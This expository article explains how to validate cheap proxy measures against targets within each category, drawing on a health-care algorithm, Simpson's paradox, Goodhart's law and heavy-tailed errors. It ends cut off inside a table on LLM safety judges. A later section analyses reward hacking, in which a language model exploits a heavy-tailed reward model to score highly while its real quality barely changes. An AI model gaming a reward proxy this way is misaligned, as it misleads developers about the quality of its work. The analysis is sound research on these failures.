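# Validating cheap proxy measures against their targets separately for each category

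## Proxies, targets and categories

A proxy is a cheap measurement that people use in place of a target, the quantity they want to know, when the target is slow, expensive or dangerous to measure. For example, schools report test scores as a proxy for education, and funders count citations as a proxy for the quality of research. Validating a proxy means measuring both the proxy and the target and checking how well the proxy predicts the target. A proxy often predicts its target better in some categories than in others, so a single figure for all categories together can make it look better or worse than it is in a particular category.

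An unusually well-documented example comes from "high-risk care management" programmes in American health care, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. The researchers had access to the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and records of how the patients fared, which outside auditors seldom get. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.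 The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern, which is reassuring because a count of diagnoses depends on doctors having made them. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending had to underrate their illness.

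To see how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. Wherever a white patient above the cut-off had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is widely quoted, but the simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which are not available a year ahead. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data, which give a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the proxy also reduced the top group's share of all spending from 16.5% to 12.1%, but this matters little if the aim is to find sick people.

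Predicted spending is the proxy here, health need the target, and race the category, meaning the class of cases within which one checks the proxy separately. The extra chronic condition among Black patients is an offset, a difference between categories in the average target value found at the same proxy score. For a score $r$ and categories $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{offset}(r) = E[\text{target} \mid \text{score}=r, A] - E[\text{target} \mid \text{score}=r, B].$$

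A proxy with an offset can still correlate well with its target. Sicker patients cost more in both groups, so an analyst who looked at either group alone would have found cost a usable proxy. The offset becomes a problem when patients from both groups compete for the same places under the same cut-off.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the thing a study claims to predict, and warns against confusing it with the variable that stands in for it. A count of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for health need, though a much closer one than spending. A close stand-in like this is usually the best measure available for a validation study.

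### Four uses of a proxy

Adebamowo and colleagues also hold that a representation is adequate only for a specified use. The main uses of proxies are to rank cases, estimate a rate, apply a threshold, and guide training or design.

Ranking is the least demanding use of a proxy. The proxy has to put cases in the right order, but its units can be meaningless. If cases from several categories go into one list, offsets must also be small, because an offset moves a whole category up or down the list.

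Someone who estimates a rate needs the level to be right on average, and can put up with a poor ordering if the errors cancel. Tests of AI safety often fall short here. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 such tests and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of test prompts that a system passes. That share is not the rate of harm in use. In their illustration Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model from the company Anthropic, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts involving hate or toxicity, so it failed a little over twice as often on the hate prompts. Requests of that kind were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives an estimated exposure about six times as high for hate as for self-harm. (The multiplication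 assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which is itself a claim about a proxy.)

When a decision depends on a threshold, what matters is how many cases the proxy puts on the wrong side of it, in each direction and in each category. Errors far from the threshold rarely change the decision. The hospital could have tolerated large errors at the 20th percentile, where nobody was going to enter the programme, but a difference of one chronic condition at the 97th percentile changed who got a nurse.

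Steering is the most demanding use of a proxy, because the target has to rise when someone deliberately raises the proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model in which this can fail. Two things have value, $x$ and $y$, the true value is $x + y$, and limited resources impose $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Only $x$ is easy to measure, so it becomes the proxy. An optimiser that maximises $x$ alone spends all its resources on it and ends at $x \approx 4.25$, $y = 0$, with a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if it started from $x = y = 3$, where the true value is 6, but a slight gain if it started from $x = y = 2$, where the true value is 4. The harm therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the proxy, and a proxy that is a useful goal for a poor performer can be destructive for a good one.

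Giving a model more data can improve its predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the target. Developers can miss this because they usually choose data by how well the model then predicts the proxy, assuming that more information cannot hurt. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their main example uses arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, since fewer are needed there to build up the same record. A model that includes neighbourhood will still rate that person the higher risk, which is correct as a forecast of arrest. But if neighbourhood has little to do with offending itself, including it makes the model worse at predicting crime.

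If a model is linear in an added input, developers should leave that input out when its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs, with the other inputs held fixed. If the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, the usual advice to use more data holds. Checking the signs is difficult in practice because it requires information about the target. Nobody has a full record of offences, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate them, and a developer in the same position has to rely on assumptions about how arrests come about.

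### Item-level and intervention-level association

Ranking, estimating and applying a threshold require item-level association, which means that cases with higher proxy scores also have higher target values. Steering requires intervention-level association, which means that changes that move the proxy also move the target by a predictable amount. A proxy can have the first without the second. For example, sicker patients cost more, but a hospital that made appointments harder to get would cut its spending without making anyone healthier. A more realistic example is care-management programmes, which, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, do not lower costs overall because they prevent some emergencies and hospital stays but raise spending on primary care and help at home. An administrator who judged a good programme by total spending could easily conclude that it had failed.

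The selection of patients also relied on an assumption about the effect of the intervention. Health systems want to enrol the people who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. This assumption turns a hard causal question into an ordinary prediction problem. It may be wrong, since some patients could be too ill for better coordination to help them much, and then even a perfect measure of need would pick the wrong people. An experiment that gives the programme to some patients and withholds it from others could show whether the assumption holds, but comparing scores with later illness could not.

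### Correlation, calibration and agreement

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points on a plot of proxy against target lie along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation, and equals the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation applied to the ranks of the values. Suppose five cases have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and target values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The proxy puts the cases in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.76 because the points follow a curve. Rank correlation is the relevant measure for ranking cases. Either measure can be calculated across all cases (the overall correlation) or within one category (the within-category correlation). The overall and within-category correlations can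 differ a great deal, and the next section explains why.

Neither coefficient changes when a constant is added to every value of a variable. For example, adding one chronic condition to every Black patient's record would not change the correlation between score and illness among Black patients. Finding such an offset requires checking calibration, which is how closely predicted values match actual ones. If a model is calibrated, about one in five of the cases it gives a 20% risk will have the event.

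Averaging can also hide calibration errors. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the health-cost example, using a public synthetic version of the data. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and detected no error overall. When they sorted the records into groups of similar patients, however, they found that the score predicted too little illness in the sickest third of the records and too much in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained inside it. A model can therefore be miscalibrated for a group for two different reasons, either because the group is concentrated where the model errs for everybody or because the model errs differently for people who are otherwise alike. Synthetic data only imitate the original records,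 so this study is better evidence for the checking method than for any fact about patients.

When the target is a yes-or-no label, people often report raw agreement, the share of cases on which proxy and target give the same label. Raw agreement is close to useless when nearly every label is the same. For example, a language model might judge whether each of 1,000 chatbot responses is harmful or harmless, with human reviewers' labels as the target. The following invented cases all have 99% raw agreement.

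| Harmful responses, per the reviewers | What the judge does | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | Marks everything harmless | 99% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 of 1,000 | Flags 10, of which 5 are harmful | 99% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 500 of 1,000 | Gets 5 harmful and 5 harmless responses wrong | 99% | 99% | 0.98 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and the harmless ones that it correctly passes. Guessing, or giving every response the same label, scores 50%. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, subtracts the agreement that would arise if judge and reviewers handed out their labels independently, each at their own usual rate. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

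$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the first row chance agreement is already 99%, so nothing remains to the judge's credit.

Balanced accuracy and kappa are not safe to compare across categories without checking how common the labels are. For example, the judge in the last row has a 1% error rate on both kinds of response. If it had the same error rates in a category where only 10 in 1,000 responses are harmful, its balanced accuracy would still be 99%, but its kappa would drop to 0.66 and about half of its flags would be false alarms.

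### Origins

Psychological testing has long checked proxies by category. In that field, criterion validity means the relation between a test score and some later result, such as college grades. Anne Cleary, in a 1968 study of Black and white students, called a test biased against or in favour of a group if it consistently predicted that group's results too low or too high, which is an offset. Medicine has a parallel tradition around surrogate endpoints, quick results such as tumour shrinkage that stand in for survival in clinical trials. The worry about pressure on a proxy came from social science and economics. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more subject it is to corruption and the more it distorts what it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. He thought achievement tests were informative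 under ordinary teaching, but much less so once scores became the goal. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Her "target" is a goal that people set, so it corresponds to the proxy here.) Later writers have divided the law into several variants, according to why the relation breaks down.

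## Theory: overall correlation, category correlation and selection

An overall correlation combines the association between proxy and target within categories with the association between their category averages. These two associations can have opposite signs, in which case the overall correlation describes neither.

### Splitting the overall covariance

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means. Write $P$ for the proxy and $T$ for the target, and let category $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of all cases, with mean proxy score $\bar P_k$ and mean target value $\bar T_k$. A case's distance from the overall mean is its distance from the mean of its own category plus that category's distance from the overall mean:

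$$P - \bar P = (P - \bar P_k) + (\bar P_k - \bar P).$$

The target splits in the same way. Multiplying the two expressions gives four products for each case. Averaged over a category, two of the products drop out, because each multiplies a constant by distances that average zero. The remaining two give

$$\operatorname{Cov}(P,T) = \sum_k w_k \operatorname{Cov}_k(P,T) + \sum_k w_k(\bar P_k - \bar P)(\bar T_k - \bar T).$$

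The first sum is the average within-category covariance and the second is the covariance of the category means. A variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so it splits in the same way.

For example, take three equally common categories in which proxy and target both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Category | Within-category correlation | Mean proxy | Mean target |
|---|---|---|---|
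| A | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

Within each category the standard deviations are 1, so the correlations equal the covariances, which average 0.6. The category means contribute $(-0.6 + 0 - 0.6)/3 = -0.4$, which is negative because the category with the highest proxy scores has the lowest target values. The overall covariance is therefore 0.2. The overall variances are 2.5 for the proxy and 1.107 for the target, so the overall correlation is $0.2/\sqrt{2.5 \times 1.107} \approx 0.12$. Most people would discard a proxy with a correlation of 0.12, but this one is an excellent measure for A and a good one for B.

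The overall correlation also depends on the mix of cases. It is 0.55 in a test set with equal numbers from A and B and none from C, but 0.04 if half the cases come from C and a quarter each from A and B. The proxy works as well within each category as before, so an overall correlation from one test set may not hold for another with a different mix.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a high overall correlation that a proxy works within each category. Suppose proxy and target are uncorrelated within each of the three categories, but both have category means of −2, 0 and 2. The average within-category covariance is 0, the means contribute 2.67, and both overall variances are 3.67, so the overall correlation is about 0.73. Within a category, selecting cases by this proxy would be no better than choosing at random. The proxy does help in choosing between categories,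 but the category label alone would work equally well.

Some studies report only one average per category. The three pairs of means have a correlation of 1 in the second example and −1 in the first, even though every within-category correlation in the first example is positive. Inferring the relation among individual cases from the relation among group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

### Simpson's paradox

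The two examples are related to Simpson's paradox, which is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had described the effect around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. The example with an overall correlation of 0.73 is one variety, Yule's association paradox, in which the whole population has an association but no subpopulation does. For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache, but the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before.

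The example with 0.12 is not a case of Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, which requires the overall association to differ in kind from the associations in all the subpopulations. Even the loosest variety, the amalgamation paradox, requires the overall value to lie outside the range of the subpopulation values, and 0.12 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. But a small change to the example, setting the target means to 0.7, 0 and −0.7, would produce a full reversal, with an overall correlation of about −0.05 and all three within-category correlations still positive. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) takes a broader view that covers both examples, pointing out that controlling for a third variable can reverse, diminish or enhance an association.

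Simpson's own figures show how a reversal arises. Overall, 20 of 40 treated patients recovered and so did 6 of 12 untreated ones, so the treatment looks useless. But treated patients did better than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13 recovered, against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The overall figures hide this difference because men recovered more often than women whether treated or not, and they made up most of the untreated group but only about a third of the treated group.

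If men and women had received the treatment in equal proportions, the effect would also have appeared in the total. The corresponding condition for a proxy is that all categories have the same mean proxy score or the same mean target value, which makes the second sum in the covariance formula zero. An analyst can meet this condition by subtracting each category's mean from its scores, which raises the correlation in the first example from 0.12 to 0.6. But 0.6 is still an average of the category correlations 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and it would badly mislead anyone working with category C.

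How often full reversals happen is unclear. In a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman, 1.67% of random tables with two groups showed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this work that Simpson's paradox should be infrequent. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, find the same number worrying because published reports of the paradox are much rarer. Random tables are poor evidence either way, since real categories tend to differ for systematic reasons. An overall correlation can also be quite misleading even when its sign is right.

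Kievit and colleagues also extend the argument to repeated measurements, where each person is a category. People who answer test questions faster than others are generally more accurate too, but each person makes more mistakes when they speed up. Speed could therefore serve as a proxy for accuracy when comparing people, but an instructor who told everyone to hurry would make them less accurate, so the item-level and intervention-level associations differ here too.

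### Restricted range and noisy measurements

Within-category correlations can differ even when the proxy is equally good everywhere. One reason is restricted range, meaning that the proxy scores in a category lie close together. Suppose the target rises by 0.8 for each unit of the proxy, with random scatter around that line of standard deviation 0.6. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.8. In a category where the proxy varies half as much, the line and the scatter are the same, but the line accounts for less of the variation in the target. If $r$ is the original correlation and $u$ is the factor by which the proxy's standard deviation changes, the new correlation is

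$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.5$ this is $0.4/\sqrt{0.52} \approx 0.55$. Selective colleges have this problem when they check how well an entrance test predicts grades, because they only see the grades of students who scored well enough to get in.

The formula assumes a straight line with the same scatter at every score, and a range that is narrow because of the proxy. Under those conditions the correlation falls but the slope and the scatter stay the same, so the slope and the scatter are better for comparing categories. If the range is narrow because a category contains only cases with similar targets, the slope changes too. When this halves the target's standard deviation, the correlation again falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.38. An analyst could easily mistake these drops for a real difference in the proxy.

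Measurement noise also lowers correlations, an effect known as attenuation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between cases. If the noise in the proxy and the noise in the target are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_P \times \text{reliability}_T}.$$

If a proxy and its target have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their observed correlation is $0.9\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.60$. The target might have the lower reliability because human reviewers disagree a lot about one type of case. In a second category where their labels have a reliability of 0.9, the same proxy would show a correlation of 0.81, and the difference would come entirely from the reviewers' greater agreement.

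The observed correlation should be corrected for noise in the target labels, which only obscures the comparison, but not for noise in the proxy, which is a real defect because people have to use the noisy scores. Correcting for the target alone gives $0.60/\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.85$, which is how well the actual scores predict the true target. Correcting for both gives 0.9, which overstates what the proxy can do. Collecting more labels per case also helps. Averaging three independent reviewers with a reliability of 0.5 each gives a reliability of 0.75, which raises the observed correlation to 0.74. None of this applies when the proxy and target share errors. For instance, if confident writing sways both a judging model and the human reviewers, their correlation comes out too high, and this formula can't correct it.

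### Selecting cases by their proxy scores

So far the proxy has only described cases. Selection means measuring it on many cases and keeping the high scorers. The simplest theory assumes that proxy and target are jointly normal, so that their scatter plot forms a single elliptical cloud with a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. If $\rho$ is their correlation and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are their standard deviations, the expected target at proxy score $p$ is

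$$E[T \mid P = p] = \bar T + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}\,(p - \bar P).$$

The expected target gain is the correlation times the proxy gain, with both gains measured in standard deviations. Keeping every case more than two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy selects the top 2.3%, whose average proxy gain is 2.37. Their expected target gain is 1.90 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.24 if it is 0.1.

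The rule does not need the proxy's error (the proxy minus the target) to be independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a normal target with variance $a$ and a normal error with variance $b$, and let the two have covariance $c$. As the cut-off $m$ rises, the mean target of the cases above it approaches

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m,$$

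where the fraction is the slope of the line in the previous formula. They assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption it can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, the slope is −0.25 and stricter selection lowers the target. But such a proxy has a negative correlation with its target over all cases, so ordinary validation would expose it.

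The correlation between proxy and target among the selected cases shrinks as selection gets stricter. In the top 2.3% of category B it is 0.41, compared with 0.8 in the whole category. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this correlation to judge whether a proxy still works under selection, and they show that it goes to zero even with normal errors, although extremely slowly. It shrinks because the top scorers have similar proxy scores, an effect called restricted range. The slope in category B is still 0.8 at the top, so each further unit of proxy brings as much target as before, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. A low correlation among top scorers is therefore weak evidence that selection has stopped working, and their average target value is a better guide.

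The gain rule can fail badly when there are several categories. In the first example, the proxy and target can be jointly normal within each category without being jointly normal overall. Suppose someone keeps all cases with a proxy score above 3.5. That cut-off is 5 standard deviations above the mean of A, 3.5 above the mean of B and 2 above the mean of C, so 99% of the selected cases come from C. The selected cases from C have an average target of −0.16. The few from B average about 3, which raises the average for the whole selection to −0.13. Picking cases at random would have given an average of 0, and applying the gain rule to the overall correlation of 0.12 would have predicted about +0.31.

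This rule keeps 0.8% of all cases. Lowering the cut-off to 3.0 keeps 2.3%, which allows a fair comparison with rules that take the categories into account.

| Rule | Cases kept | Where they come from | Mean target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy above 3.5 | 0.8% | 99% from C | −0.13 |
| Proxy above 3.0 | 2.3% | 98% from C | −0.15 |
| Top 2.3% within each category | 2.3% | A, B and C equally | +1.42 |
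| Top 2.3% by predicted target | 2.3% | 83% from A, 17% from B | +2.19 |

The last rule replaces each score by the expected target for its category, for instance $0.4 + 0.9(p + 1.5)$ in A, and then ranks all cases together. It does best because it corrects the offsets as well as the slopes. It also requires the most information, since finding the lines means measuring the target in every category. It takes nothing from C, which would be unacceptable if the purpose were, say, to choose test cases that cover every type of harm. Taking the top share of each category is then the sensible compromise, though the cases it takes from C are still no better than average.

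As the single cut-off rises, the mean target of the survivors falls from +0.11 at a cut-off of −1 to −0.03 at 1 and −0.15 at 3. It becomes positive again only above about 5.3, a score that roughly one case in 40,000 reaches. Over the middle of this range the proxy score keeps rising while the target falls, which is called overoptimisation. It happens here even though the relations are linear, the errors are normal and nobody is trying to game the score. A category with high proxy scores, low target values and a weak correlation is enough to cause it.

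### The four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. These four variants come from Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which explains them with examples from basketball.

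Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the gain rule. A case with a very high proxy score probably has both a high target value and a lucky error, so on average its target value is less exceptional than its score. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Every imperfect proxy has this shortfall. It is mild because the highest scorer is still the best choice when nothing else is known. It matters more when somebody needs to know the chosen case's target value. The remedy in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is to calculate the expected target value for that score, or to measure the chosen case again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first. Machine-learning researchers take a second measurement of this kind when they set aside part of their data for testing.

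This may not deserve to be called Goodhart's law. A reply to the post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it becomes very broad. The objection is fair, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, whereas in the regressional case the regularity was always imperfect and remains intact.

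In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and target changes at extreme scores. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. A simple model may fit the ordinary range but leave out terms that matter further out, or the regime may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond those it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the theory of artificial agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt, with little or no warning.

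Extremal effects do not occur in a jointly normal distribution, but a limit on the possible scores can introduce them. Suppose proxy and target are correlated normal scores, except that no case can lie outside a large circle around the average. Choosing the case with the highest proxy score from a few hundred improves both scores. With an enormous number of cases, however, the boundary determines the result despite the correlation: the chosen case will be at the point on the circle where the proxy is greatest, and the target there is only average.

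Without category labels, the three-category example looks like a change of regime, because nearly every case with a score above about 3 follows the shallow line of category C. Once the cases are labelled, each category shows only a regressional shortfall, and known offsets account for the rest. Validating by category can therefore make some extremal effects predictable, but not for scores higher than any in the validation sample or for categories that nobody has sampled.

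Causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes to change the proxy instead of choosing among existing cases. A person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant list three forms, in which somebody acts on a shared cause of proxy and target, on an intermediate step between target and proxy, or on the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Teaching general exam technique, for example, acts on a shared cause of scores on two correlated tests. Students do better on both, but their scores on one test then predict their scores on the other less well.

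Causal Goodhart does not arise when one only selects cases that already have high scores. A developer who chooses between two finished programs by their test results cannot run into it, because the choice does not alter either program. It can arise when a developer trains a program to score higher, because training changes the program. Item-level correlations cannot rule out causal Goodhart, however finely one divides the categories.

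Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own, such as an aspiring professional who lies about his height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party knows how the regulator will select and exploits it from cases where the regulator's own incentives produce the behaviour. The second kind is known as the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* considers the adversarial variant too broad to be of much use, and it does overlap with the other three. An adversary can push cases into an extreme range, add to the error or tamper with the proxy directly. A single failure can be both adversarial and causal, because "adversarial" describes who applies the pressure while the other terms describe how the relation breaks.

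### Heavy-tailed errors

How much strict selection achieves also depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as the value increases. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is enormous, whereas two light-tailed quantities would more likely both be fairly large.

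Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a target, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an independent error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1. A target value above 10 practically never occurs, but one error in a thousand is above 10. Nearly every case with a proxy score above 10 therefore has a huge error and a fairly ordinary target. The mean target is about 1.1 for cases scoring above 4, about 0.3 above 10, and about 0.03 above 100. Mild selection on the proxy therefore raises the mean target, but selecting only scores above 100 is almost no better than choosing at random.

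Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. For selection by a cut-off, they assume that the error is independent of the target and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and that the target has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, the mean target of the selected cases returns to the mean of all cases as the cut-off rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the mean target ends up no lower than it was without selection.

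Selection works much better when the error has a light tail. If the error is again independent of the target, its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit, then the mean target of the selected cases grows without bound as selection becomes stricter. Exponential errors lie on the border between the two results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that, with exponential errors and a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection raises the mean target up to a point and then has no further effect.

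El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among top scorers becomes negative when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's. As a rough limit, they suggest selecting at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of cases. This is about half the cases with a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% with 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few proxies come near that, so applying the limit everywhere would rule out most strict selection. But the limit only makes sense for errors with thick tails, and much stricter selection is safe with normal errors.

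Kwa and colleagues mainly study the training of language models. Developers commonly build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is the proxy for the target, which is the response's real quality. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the original and trained models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

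With a heavy-tailed reward, this protection can fail completely. Suppose a model's responses earn a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and its behaviour shifts so that this happens with probability $1/t$. The average reward rises by more than 1, because rewards above $t$ now occur once in $t$ responses. For $t = 1{,}000$ the KL divergence is only about 0.013, and it approaches zero as $t$ grows. Raising the probabilities a little more can make the average reward arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces a response with an extremely high score, so the quality of its work hardly changes. With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small increase in the average.

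This proves that such models exist, but training does not necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that under the usual fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case quality might improve as well. Capping the reward would also rule out the catastrophic case, but it can do harm when the true target is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

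They also checked the tails of two fairly small, openly available reward models. The rewards for 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The rewards for 30,000 strings of random text looked light-tailed for one reward model and were ambiguous for the other. A search for text with unusually high rewards found nothing extreme enough to matter. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

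Experiments on reward models find that quality eventually falls with more optimisation, although it should keep improving if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that responses with large errors also tend to be bad. Independence is the weakest assumption in their light-tailed results, and they show that an obvious way of relaxing it fails.

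In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for targets outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with variance 4 and an average of zero at every target value. All the errors are light-tailed, but very high scores come almost entirely from cases with targets inside the range, because only these have any error. Kwa and colleagues state that the mean target goes to 0 under strict selection. It goes to 1, because among these cases those with targets near 1 need a smaller error to reach a high score. Their conclusion still holds, since the mean target approaches an unremarkable value instead of growing without limit. The example also illustrates a problem with categories, because the proxy is perfect in one group of cases and noisy in another, and strict selection takes nearly everything from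 the noisy group.

Other forms of dependence between the error and the target are worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the target is always positive and large errors occur mainly where it is small. Strict selection then drives the target towards zero, its lower bound. Lighter tails make the fall faster, because under their construction an error of a given size then goes with an even smaller target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the thickness of the error's tail depend on the target. The expected target can then fall without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every target value. A validation study that reported only the average error and its variance would not reveal this problem.

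Limited resources are one reason to expect error and target to be dependent in practice. In Neth's two-good model, maximising one good left nothing for the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a similar result for any number of goods that draw on the same limited resources. Maximising the proxy pushes whatever it leaves out to its lowest possible level. For example, a department that rewards only the number of publications will end up with many variations on the same paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that such optimisation eventually does harm, but Neth points out that their result guarantees this only if the neglected goods can fall low enough.

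## Comparing proxy and target on the same items: AI judges and lie detectors

The most direct way to validate a proxy is to measure proxy and target on the same items and compare them within each category. The comparison requires trustworthy target labels that do not depend on the proxy, and enough items in each category. With 50 items per category, an observed agreement of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a five-point gap between two such categories could easily be due to chance.

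AI developers have two cheap proxies that suit this design. One is a language model that replaces human reviewers in judging whether another model's output is harmful. The other is a lie detector, which estimates whether a model believes what it says.

### Language models as judges of harmful output

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on two categories of request. The advice category had 300 requests for decisions or guidance in regulated fields, such as whether to grant someone a loan. The violence category had 56 requests about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote the answers, and Google Translate put each request and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Every judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each version,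 including whether the answer was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave enough warnings.

The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so the study measures the judges' consistency, not their correctness. A judge that gives opposite verdicts on two faithful translations must be wrong about one of them, but a consistent judge could still be wrong every time.

The results for the safety question are below. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which here measures how well each judge's verdicts agree across the six languages. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, and it works for any number of raters.

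| Judge | Advice: alpha | Advice: raw agreement | Violence: alpha | Violence: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
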